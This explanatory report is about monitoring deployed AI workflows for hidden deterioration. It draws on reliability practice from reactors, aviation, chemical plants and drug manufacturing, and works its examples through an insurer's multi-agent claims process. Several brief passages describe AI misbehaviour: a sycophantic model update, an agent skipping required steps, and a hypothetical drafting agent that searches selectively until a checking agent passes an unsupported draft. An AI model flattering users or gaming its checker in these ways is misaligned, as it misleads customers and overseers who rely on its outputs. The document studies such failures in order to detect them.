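A British study shows that hospitals can monitor more than many do. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform by using stored X-rays to simulate live use at two NHS trusts. The platform tracks chest X-rays, the outputs of two commercial AI products and how often staff accept those outputs, and it requires no confirmed diagnoses. For each finding, such as a particular abnormality, a cumulative-sum chart compares the product's outputs with those expected from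 the patients' age and sex.

They also followed eight readers through ten sessions over three months. Acceptance of the AI's output stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It resembles the case of the insurer's handler, who reads less each month. But the readers may also have learned that the AI was usually right, and the study did not measure whether their decisions got worse.

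The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the data too late at one site, so they have no results there for changes in images or AI outputs.

### Why organisations don't monitor more

Rao and colleagues' NIST report gives the broadest list of obstacles. It records comments from three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and compared them with the literature. The report doesn't estimate how many organisations face each obstacle. It also doesn't separate missing methods from unused ones, though many of the obstacles it lists involve one of these two problems.

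| Obstacle in the NIST report | Example in the claims workflow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers are late, costly or unavailable | A customer with a valid claim gives up after a refusal | Methods, and money for audits |
| Few trusted standards for monitoring | The team can't tell which monitoring product works | Methods |
| Little knowledge of how people adapt to AI | The handler gradually stops opening invoices | Methods |
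| No baseline or limit that triggers action | Nobody recorded the error rate in the first month | Use |
| Logs are scattered across systems | Nobody can match a letter to the passages behind it | Use |
| Tracking over long periods takes extra work | The team deletes old drafts to save storage | Use |
| Competitive pressure and cost | A manager cuts the audit to pay for a new feature | Use |
| Suppliers release new versions rapidly | The provider updates the drafting agent's model overnight | Control over the supplier |

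Participants in the NIST workshops and the agent developers interviewed by Pan and colleagues both raised the cost of expert judgement. Two of the developer teams, including the one for insurance claims, needed months to collect and label data for a test set. Workshop participants also said that customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Suppliers may therefore have little reason to offer it outside fields such as medical devices, where the law can require monitoring after sale.

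Unclear ownership is harder to measure. Luis and colleagues list unclear responsibilities and a shortage of specialist staff among the obstacles in radiology. In the US survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, and 58% named at least three. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operational staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same models. However, each body may assume that another is doing the work. In the survey, 18% of respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch, which fits this possibility. But the respondent was typically the chief information officer, and some may not have sat on the responsible committee.

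Evidence is thinner for alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because they get too many. The NIST report mentions it only in connection with requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, which most users ignore and mainly unhappy ones answer. The Michigan hospital that paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained is a better example, although those alerts were about patients rather than the condition of the model. Monitoring a model could plausibly cause the same problem, because a team that runs many control charts gets regular false alarms and may stop investigating them.

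Providers' changes affect almost everyone who rents a model. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models from outside providers. Teams adapt their instructions and tests to the behaviour of one model, and a newer model can break the workflow even if it is more capable. One team therefore runs old models alongside new ones, which gives it time to test the replacements until the provider retires the old versions. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) summarises an October 2026 webinar where practitioners also discussed drift in meaning and in embeddings, and recommended evaluating models continuously.

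### How the surveys compare with the case reports

The surveys show that the gap comes from both a lack of methods and a failure to use existing ones, in proportions that vary by system. Good methods exist for a single prediction model whose outcomes are known within days, but many hospitals don't apply them consistently. Researchers have published few methods that a team could apply to groups of agents that change over months.

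The case reports partly support this. Most of the interviewed teams relied on A/B tests and user feedback, and OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after good results from both. But Anthropic used far more checks than most of these teams, namely benchmarks, canary releases, code reviews and end-to-end tests, and still missed faults for weeks. Ordinary checks would therefore help many organisations, but they would not be enough.

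Developers and case reports also differ on the cause. Of 29 respondents with deployed agents, 11 ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their greatest challenge, and only one ranked transparency and governance first. Yet some published failures began with a management decision. OpenAI released its update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence for speed. Developers may notice technical problems more readily than problems in how their organisation makes decisions.

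Self-reports can show which checks people believe they have and what makes those checks difficult, but not how often silent failures happen, because respondents can't report failures that nobody has noticed. A hospital that doesn't monitor its AI system would report no problems, just like a hospital whose system hasn't declined. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could find failures that the teams don't know about.

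## Practices for finding hidden deterioration in other industries

Safety equipment can also fail without anyone noticing. A shut-off valve can seize years before anyone needs it, while the plant keeps running normally. Several industries have developed routines, often after an accident, for finding such faults early. The few trials of similar routines on AI have been small or simulated.

### Proof tests of standby equipment

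The NRX research reactor at Chalk River, Canada, started up in 1947 with 18 shut-off rods, which its operators later reduced to 12. Compressed air was supposed to drive the rods into the core in an emergency. Breckon and Collins report in *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors* that rods jammed 62 times in the five years before a serious accident in December 1952. In the accident, some rods did not go in fully, and operators had to stop the reactor by draining its heavy water. Boyd writes in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that the accident made Canada reconsider reactor safety from first principles.

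NRX eventually got six electrically driven rods and an automatic drain, each able to stop the reactor alone. Over the next five and a half years, rods failed to descend fully four times, and staff found all four failures during tests with the reactor shut down. That is 0.12 failures per rod per year, compared with 0.7 to 1 for the old rods. Most of this improvement probably came from the new design, since a test doesn't stop a rod from jamming, but the tests revealed the four failures before an emergency. The new circuits also forced staff to respond to faults. One slow rod or valve raised an alarm, and if a second was slow, nobody could restart the reactor without the superintendent's key.

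A proof test makes standby equipment do its job on purpose, so that staff can find and repair hidden failures. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure rises with time until somebody reveals and repairs it. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds them all. The probability that the equipment is out of action t hours after a test is

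1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

if λt is small. It rises in a straight line from 0 to λT, so the average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

If equipment develops hidden failures at a rate of 2 per million hours, testing it yearly gives an average unavailability of 0.0088, or a 1 in 114 chance that it fails when someone needs it. Testing it monthly reduces this to about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,370.

Testing more often can make equipment less available, because it is out of service during each test. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include this time, along with repair time, when calculating unavailability. If each test takes one hour and repairs are rare, the fraction of time the equipment is unavailable is about λT/2 + 1/T, where λ is the failure rate per hour and T is the number of hours between tests. This is lowest at T = √(2/λ), which is 1,000 hours in the example.

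| Test interval | Hidden failures (λT/2) | Time spent testing (1/T) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0088 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |
| Six weeks (1,000 hours) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| One month | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| One week | 0.0002 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |

Running a test more often also doesn't help with failures it can't detect. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up figures for a valve with a failure rate of 0.016 a year. With a full test every four years, its average unavailability is 0.032. Adding a quarterly test that moves the valve only part of the way reduces this to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not get it below 0.014, because only the full test can find some of the valve's failure modes.

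A test can cause a hidden failure. At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, a petrol tank had a gauge and an independent switch that was supposed to stop the flow if the tank got too full. On 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck, the switch didn't work and over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* explains that staff test such switches by raising a lever to simulate a high level. They then have to return the lever and padlock it, or the switch may not work. According to COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account, the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it, and the periodic tests left the switch effectively inoperable. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers,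 notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not.

#### Known-answer claims

For the insurer, the equivalent of a proof test is to send invented claims with agreed answers through the whole live workflow, from form to letter. One might be for a burst pipe, filed just after a policy renewal with no date of loss. Unlike a release check, such a test covers the models, document store and handler's habits as they are now. Airport security similarly tests its screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Pan and colleagues' paper on reliability engineering for AI lists errors on "sentinel" cases among the signs of drift.

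The insurer would have to stop the payments and delete the invented letters from the document store afterwards. Otherwise the test could damage the system, as the Buncefield tests did, because a later search might return an invented letter as a precedent.

HSE's formula applies to equipment that people need at most once a year and test much more often. The claims workflow handles about 1,000 real claims between weekly tests, so a fault will usually affect real customers before a test detects it. The formula can still estimate the share of claims handled while the workflow has an undetected fault. Suppose a new fault appears every 200 working days on average and the next test finds it.

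| Test interval | Share of time with a hidden fault | Claims affected, out of 50,000 a year | Wrong letters, if a fault spoils 3% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month (21 working days) | 5.25% | 2,625 | 79 |
| Week (5 working days) | 1.25% | 625 | 19 |
| Day | 0.25% | 125 | 4 |

These figures are optimistic because a small test can miss a fault that spoils only 3% of claims. Fifty representative claims would include at least one spoiled claim 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). If the insurer uses the same 50 every week, a test that misses a fault once may keep missing it, just as the partial test can't find some valve failures. Drawing new claims each week avoids this, but people must first agree on the correct answers for them.

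The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. *Reliability Concepts*, a training module for reactor staff, teaches that many machines follow a "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate is high when they are new, low and steady for years, and high again as they wear out. A model update can return a workflow to the start of this curve, so the insurer should run its known-answer claims immediately after every change it knows about. Regular tests are then mainly for changes it doesn't know about. The growing document store may also raise the failure rate over time. If the rate doubles in a year, the insurer has to test twice as often to keep the same average. Correcting one bad letter also leaves all the others in the store, so the workflow doesn't start the next interval as good as new, as a repaired valve does.

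The insurer should also check how well its test detects deterioration. *MeshHeal* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a network of AI agents receives 504 tasks. Halfway through, two of the agents switch from a strong model to a weak one, while their names, declared abilities and links stay the same. The insurer could make the same swap in a copy of its workflow and count how many known-answer claims it takes to detect the change.

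### Inspecting for growing cracks

A proof test is best suited to equipment that either works or doesn't. Aircraft engineers have more experience with gradual failure because metal cracks grow a little with every flight. In December 1969 a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing and crashed after only about 100 flight hours because a steel fitting in the wing had a manufacturing flaw that inspectors had missed. Designers had usually tested sound parts to calculate a safe service life, after which parts were replaced. After the crash, the Air Force told them to assume that critical parts were already cracked when new. US regulators adopted a similar approach for airliners, called damage tolerance, in 1978.

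Engineers need three quantities for this: the smallest crack that an inspector can reliably find, the critical length at which the part may break, and the growth rate between the two. A common formula for the growth rate is Paris's law,

da/dN = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

where a is the crack's length, N is the number of load cycles, and ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies in each cycle. ΔK increases with the square root of a, and laboratory tests give C and m. If m is 2, the crack doubles in length at regular intervals. Suppose inspectors can find a crack of 2 mm, the critical length is 50 mm, and the crack doubles every 3,000 flights. It then takes about 13,900 flights to grow from one length to the other. Inspecting every 4,600 flights gives inspectors three chances to find it.

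Damage tolerance can fail if cracks interact. In 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant, after many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Each crack was much less dangerous alone. Engineers therefore had to consider widespread small damage as well as single long cracks. Testers of AI workflows similarly have to consider small errors that combine.

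The insurer could calculate audit intervals in the same way. Suppose its normal error rate is 5%, and it considers 10% unacceptable. An audit of about 820 claims would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the error rate grows by 0.2 percentage points a week, it takes 15 weeks to go from 7% to 10%, so an audit every five weeks gives the insurer three chances to detect the rise by the time it reaches 10%.

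But the insurer first has to measure that growth rate, which is small compared with the noise. If the true growth is 0.2 points a week and the insurer audits 475 claims a week, a straight line fitted to 13 weeks of results would give an estimate somewhere between about 0.05 and 0.35 points a week. To be safe, the insurer should plan for 0.35. At that rate, the error rate would rise from 7% to 10% in less than nine weeks, and the insurer would need an audit about every three weeks. A useful growth rate therefore has to be an upper limit, be measured against independent answers, and stay valid until the next audit.

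Engineers can measure crack growth quickly by bending a part thousands of times in a laboratory. Pan and colleagues suggest an equivalent for AI, "use-rate acceleration", in which testers run tasks at a much higher rate than usual. The insurer could send a year of old claims through a copy of its workflow in a week, let the copy's document store fill up, and audit the letters from each simulated month. This would measure how errors caused by old letters grow, but not what happens when a handler reads less or the provider changes the model.

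Nobody seems to have published a trial that sets audit intervals for an AI workflow from a measured growth rate. Existing measurements suggest that this method would work only for some kinds of decline. In the document-editing experiments by Laban and colleagues, about 80% of the damage came in sudden large drops, and no inspection interval gives much warning of those. One neural network tested by Vela and colleagues performed well for a year and then deteriorated quickly, so its early growth rate would have been misleading. Damage tolerance is more promising for problems that accumulate slowly, such as outdated clauses in the document store.

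### Routine flights and near misses

Accidents are too rare to show an airline whether its safety is declining. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and a risk of one fatal accident per million flights would expect one every ten years. Flight data monitoring uses recordings from ordinary flights instead. Software flags events such as excessive speed on the approach to landing, and analysts track how often they occur. If 3% of approaches are unstable, the airline has about 3,000 a year. A rise to 3.3% adds 300, more than five times the typical random variation. International rules have required such programmes for large airliners since 2005.

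Confidential reporting can reveal problems that flight recorders miss. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach TWA. After the crash, the US aviation authority set up a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

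It is hard to say how many accidents either practice has prevented. Airlines introduced them alongside better aircraft, warning systems and training, and careful airlines may also have adopted them earlier. The number of reports alone can't establish a trend, because a rise may only mean that people are reporting more of the problems they notice.

The claims workflow also produces routine data that can reveal a change before anyone knows whether its decisions were right. The insurer could record how often a date is missing, how many searches the drafting agent makes before the checking agent accepts its draft, and whether the handler opens the invoice. If the handler normally opens 60% of invoices but opens only 55% one week, the drop is about three times the random variation expected for 1,000 claims.

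Airlines know from accident investigations and physics why a fast approach is dangerous, but AI teams often don't know which events predict wrong answers. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) tested one candidate by planting decoys among the tools agents could choose. Agents that chose the decoys more often tended to complete fewer tasks, but the correlation was only −0.34. The test used artificial tool outputs for its 120 tasks, so it measured whether agents completed the procedure, not whether their final answers were true. The decoys also caused several models to complete fewer tasks, which is a reason not to plant decoys in live work.

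Google has developed software that looks for recurring problems in an agent's ordinary sessions. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes how the software analyses live sessions, verifies patterns of failure and searches a copy of the deployed source code for their causes. In a replay of 32 sessions, the agent under test bypassed seat selection in 15 before developers changed its prompts and in two afterwards. The number of sessions in which it left out a dietary preference fell from seven to zero.

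The drop from 15 to two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small. Even if the sessions were a random sample, the true rate of seat-selection errors after the change could be from about 1% to 21%, and the rate of dietary errors could be as high as 9%. If the developers wrote the new prompts after studying those same sessions, results on new customers may be worse. The replay is evidence that a team can find and correct an existing error this way. To detect a gradual decline, the team would have to count the same errors in comparable sessions every week.

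Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* recommends scoring live traffic and test cases the same way, so that a change in live scores reflects the agent rather than the scoring method. But harder requests could also lower the score, such as when a storm brings more handwritten invoices. An airline has a similar problem when it flies to more difficult airports, so it has to compare flights to the same airport.

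Self-driving cars provide a field record of something close to near misses, together with the number of miles driven. Companies that test them on public roads in California report "disengagements", in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, using the model

expected events in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

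Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2% a month (β = −0.021), but this trend could easily be chance. It looks like a weak improvement under the simplest model, which gives a standard error of 0.011. However, Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that this model assumes, and correcting for this raises the standard error to 0.016. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement after the correction. Ranking the companies by total disengagements would also have given a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

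A disengagement is not a crash, and the record omits errors that never led to a disengagement. The insurer would have the same gap if its handlers reported every draft they corrected. A fall in corrections might mean that drafts had improved or that handlers had stopped reading them. Pilots usually know when they have narrowly avoided an accident, but a handler who never opens the invoice does not know what is wrong with the draft. Reports could still capture vague early impressions, such as the feeling among OpenAI's testers that the new GPT-4o was slightly off. Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports without a denominator only to classify causes, not to estimate rates.

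### Control charts after approval

In the early 1970s, contaminated infusion fluids infected hospital patients in Britain and the United States. Testing finished bottles gave little protection. If one bottle in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one. Regulators therefore began requiring evidence that the manufacturing process itself worked. At first, manufacturers often provided this evidence mainly at launch, by making a few successful batches. US guidance from 2011 added a stage called continued process verification, in which the manufacturer collects and analyses production data for as long as it makes the drug.

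Suppose a tablet may contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose, and batches normally average 100% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The manufacturer sets alarm limits three standard deviations from the average, at 97.6% and 102.4%. A batch at 97.2% passes its release test but triggers an investigation. The manufacturer can therefore discover that a machine is wearing out while all its products are still legal to sell. A cumulative-sum chart of the same measurements can detect smaller lasting changes. The harm these methods have prevented is hard to measure because manufacturers improved their equipment and release tests over the same years.

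An AI team can easily copy this part by basing its alarm limits on the workflow's normal results instead of the minimum for release. Label delay, the wait to learn the right answers, is harder to deal with. Drug manufacturers largely avoid it because a laboratory can determine the dose in a tablet within hours. The FAMOS feasibility study by Luis and colleagues, the simulation at two NHS trusts, tested control charts without using the right answers. It used 898 X-rays from one trust and 564 from the other, and several of its authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

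The platform first looked for unusual images. At the first site it flagged 78 of 898 (8.7%), and about 90% of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. The flags are useful to staff who can repeat a bad X-ray, but the number of flags is little help in detecting drift, because the researchers had used the same images to set a threshold that roughly 10% would exceed. A rate near 8.7% was therefore almost guaranteed.

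The researchers designed the control charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that an AI product reports a finding. If a product normally reports a finding on 10% of X-rays, doubling the odds raises that to about 18%. A slow decline would have to go quite far to reach that size. The charts raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other, although neither supplier updated its product during the study. Each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, and the researchers did not adjust for running many of them. Two products with 40 findings between them would need 80 charts, two per finding to cover rises and falls, and could be expected to raise four false alarms. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the four alarms in the study were false.

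The clearest change was in the readers. At the second site, the fitted probability that a reader accepted the AI's output rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02), yet none of the four readers there crossed the limits on their own control chart. One reader's chart line rose towards the limit while another's fell. Four readers with 180 X-rays each are too few to show how common such a change is. These readers worked alongside their normal clinical duties, whereas those at the first site had dedicated sessions, so workload might explain part of the difference between the sites.

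A hospital could find out whether such a rise reflects justified trust or automation bias by adding some X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, including a few that the AI is known to get wrong. If readers accept more of the correct outputs and still reject the wrong ones, their trust is justified. Some hospitals already do broader monitoring routinely. The Mayo Clinic, for example, checks usage, failures, data drift and user feedback at daily, weekly and annual intervals (Luis et al.).

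## Practices for controlling interactions and accumulated change

Inspections and control charts detect deterioration that has already begun. Other practices deal with its causes by examining changes before they take effect, adding up the changes already made, and looking for unsafe combinations of parts that each work as intended. In the well-documented case of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, one of Sidney Dekker's examples of drift, nobody added up the changes.

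### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A long screw turning in a nut tilts the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that controls pitch. The nut's threads had worn until they sheared off. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US accident investigators to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication. It also criticises two maintenance intervals that the airline had lengthened with the FAA's approval.

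| Year | Lubrication of the screw and nut | Check for wear |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 flight hours | – |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | – |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |

The lubrication interval grew fivefold between 1987 and 1996. The investigators could not find out how the airline had justified the first three extensions. For the last one, it cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The people who set that figure had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours or consulted the design engineers.

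To justify the last extension of the wear-check interval, the airline gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft. The extension covered a whole package of tasks, and the airline took out two with a record of problems, but nobody assessed the wear check separately. The investigators were concerned that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of recorded trouble as enough reason to check less often. Some of the increase happened without a decision, because the new limits were set in months and the aircraft were flying more hours each month. The interval grew by 15% in months but by about half in flight hours.

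The two extensions made each other more dangerous. At the last check, in September 1997, mechanics measured 0.84 and 1.02 mm of play between screw and nut, against a limit of 1.02 mm. The investigators calculated that the threads start to give way at about 2.4 mm. To reach that point in the 9,000 flight hours after the check, the nut must have worn at about six times the expected rate. If it wore steadily, a check after 5,000 hours, the 1985 interval, would have found about 1.7 mm of play, far above the limit but below the point where the threads give way. With good lubrication, the longer interval between checks might have done no harm.

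The NTSB asked the FAA to require technical data and analysis for each maintenance task before an airline changes its interval. It also asked the FAA to review existing intervals against the original designers' assumptions and to allow for a missed task. This avoids a baseline that moves with each extension. The airline's own rules had let it extend some intervals by up to 10% of the current figure without FAA approval, so eight such extensions could have more than doubled an interval (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The lubrication extensions were each larger than 10%.

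### Management of change

Since 1992, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will take or last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected staff before the changed process starts.

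The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one. This exemption would be risky for language models, because nobody can fully specify their behaviour. The insurer should therefore treat a new model version as a change even if the provider calls it compatible.

A change can cause harm far from where it was made, or much later. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* advises considering every part of a plant, because the affected part may be remote from the change. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* describes a plant where an undocumented practice let flammable liquid collect in a tank. Some operators knew and drained the liquid periodically, but the permit for a later cleaning job did not mention it, and the tank exploded during the work.

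#### Reviewing accumulated change

Management of change works only if somebody recognises a change to review. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) covers "creeping change", small unplanned changes that add up to a significant one. Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, give the example of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks on these aircraft had increased fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year, but nobody had analysed the trend because each leak seemed low-risk.

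In one review method, managers, engineers and operators go through a list of keywords and recall what has changed. Three pilots at energy sites took a day each. The teams found a study that had stalled when the person doing it changed jobs, difficulties in keeping plant diagrams current, and a need for rules on overriding automatic shutdowns. One site had recently updated its main hazard study, yet the team still found that changes made to solve earlier problems had caused new ones.

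*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes how the energy company E.ON adapted the method. Its teams look back five years, about as far as they expect staff to remember reliably. They normally skip any change that has already passed a formal review. In one example, staff had moved a heat detector away from a boiler to stop false alarms. The team asked for an independent assessment of whether it would still detect a fire.

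In another example, a waste-heat boiler had gone through many changes, all formally reviewed, but the team wanted its hazard study redone to cover them together. They would have missed the need for this if they had looked only for unreviewed changes, but E.ON's template also includes a question about whether the same equipment has been changed many times.

Five years is too long for the insurer because its provider will probably have retired several model versions by then. The insurer could review the workflow every quarter, comparing the current version with the last one it assessed as a whole.

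| Part of the workflow | What to record | Combined effect to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every version, and the fault that each instruction was meant to fix | An instruction to add tax remains after the extraction model has begun to include it |
| Models | Version, settings and dates of updates | The drafting and checking agents now run on the same model |
| Tools | Data fields, permissions, limits and thresholds | The search returns fewer passages, so the checking agent no longer sees the exclusion |
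| Data | Documents added or withdrawn, and the share written by the workflow itself | Old letters outnumber current policy wordings in search results |
| People | Time per file and share of invoices opened | The handler reads less just as the checking agent becomes less strict |

Thirty changes in a quarter make 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), which is too many to test one by one. The team can focus on pairs where one change alters what another component receives, and run the same full set of claims through the old and new workflows. It should save the old workflow's results, because the provider may withdraw the old model before the next review.

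### Two ways of looking for unsafe interactions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components and write down how each could fail, why, what would happen and how anyone would notice. Many teams also rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. The insurer might rate a misread invoice amount at 7 × 3 × 4 = 84. Ranking failures by this product can be misleading, since a rare but catastrophic fault at 10 × 1 × 8 = 80 would rank lower.

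FMEA works well for failures such as an outdated search index or an unresponsive tool. It easily misses failures that arise from interactions, because a component that meets its specification has no obvious failure to list. Pan and colleagues extend the method for AI to four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. Analysts can then list endless retries as a failure of the loop, but only if they think of it.

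Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses the organisation wants to avoid. Analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of human or software controllers, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then ask when each command would be unsafe, even if every part works as designed.

#### A worked example

Consider the loop in which the insurer's checking agent returns an unsupported draft and the drafting agent searches again.

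The loss is a payment that the policy does not cover. The hazard is that the handler receives an unjustified draft that appears to be supported. In the control structure, the handler supervises the checking agent, which controls the drafting agent by passing or returning its drafts. The checking agent sees the current draft, the claim record and the passages from the latest search, but not the earlier attempts. The next step is to test the command "pass" against STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

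| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a needed command | The checking agent keeps returning a sound draft, and the customer waits |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | It passes a draft that cites one favourable passage after several searches found unfavourable ones |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It passes the draft before the search has returned the latest policy amendment |
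| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The pass remains valid after the customer sends a corrected invoice |

The second row is the unsafe interaction. The analysts now ask how it could arise, and the control structure suggests that it could happen because the checking agent cannot see that the drafting agent has been searching selectively. If each new search independently has a 10% chance of finding a passage that gets a weak claim past the checking agent, the chance that the claim passes within ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

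The analysts derive two design constraints from this scenario. The checking agent must receive the passages from every attempt, and after two failed attempts the claim must go to the handler with its full history. The two-attempt limit alone reduces the chance of a wrong pass to 19% (1 − 0.9²). If 4% of claims reach the limit, the handler gets eight extra files a day. The insurer can test both constraints with weak claims whose correct answers it knows.

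#### Use on AI, cost and disagreement

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that Google's reliability engineers adopted STPA to manage interactions as well as individual failures. Google also uses a related method to investigate incidents, including one involving misnamed cities in Google Maps. Google's use of these methods is evidence that the approach is practical for large software systems, but it does not show how many outages the approach prevents.

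The main obstacle is the staff time required. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models partly because STPA generates so many linked documents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model check every command for all four types of unsafe action. With models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If four people spent 15 minutes discussing each one, the review would take 45 to 183 hours of staff time.

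The results also depend on the analyst. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of their 29 safety principles appeared in the output. A pair of strong models produced 26, and a weaker pair produced 15. The count relied on matching words, so it could miss a principle that a model had phrased differently. The tool's original method for comparing two analyses reported total disagreement whenever models used different names for the same controller. Matching by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching by words. These analysts were AI models, and human teams might differ more or less. The insurer could have two teams analyse the same workflow separately and then discuss only the hazards that one of them missed.

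### Safety cases with live indicators

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims that evidence can support. The case can easily go out of date because most of the evidence is collected before approval. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. For example, a developer might claim that its car loses track of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters. If road data show that this happens three times as often, part of the safety argument has failed, even though the car has hit no one.

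The insurer might claim that at most one letter in 1,000 goes out with a wrong decision. It supports this with three claims, using the figures from the earlier example of backup defences: at most 5% of drafts are wrong, the checking agent catches at least 95% of those, and the handler catches at least 80% of the rest. If the two checks miss errors independently, at most about one letter in 2,000 will be wrong. The insurer needs separate evidence for that independence. To test the claim about the handler, it mixes 50 realistic wrong drafts into each month's files and makes sure none of these letters are sent. It raises an alarm if the handler catches fewer than 35. A handler who catches 80% of wrong drafts on average would trigger that alarm in about 3% of months.

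One month the handler catches only 31, or 62%. The supporting claim is now almost certainly false, and the expected rate of wrong letters has risen to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.00095. That is still just below one in 1,000, and no complaints have arrived. Suppose a manager again wants to switch to a cheaper checking agent, one that catches 90% of wrong drafts. Under the old assumption about the handler, the workflow would exactly meet its limit. With the measured figure, it would send out almost two wrong letters per 1,000. The manager can therefore see from the indicator that the switch is unsafe before making it.

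Work on AI since 2025 has covered parts of this approach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examined a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. It sought to identify causes of a leak that a company could use to check whether its safety case was complete. Pan and colleagues propose a "reliability case" whose evidence expires when the model, documents or tools change. They present it as part of a general programme and report no results from a company that has maintained one.

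If all evidence expired at every change, an insurer that makes 30 changes a quarter would have to gather it all again every three days. The insurer therefore needs to record which components each piece of evidence depends on. A new letter template need not invalidate the extraction model's results, but a new extraction model affects almost every later step. Expiry works only for changes the insurer knows about, so the insurer still needs live indicators in case a provider updates a model without notice.

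### Rules for medical devices and high-risk AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get future changes approved in advance. It submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

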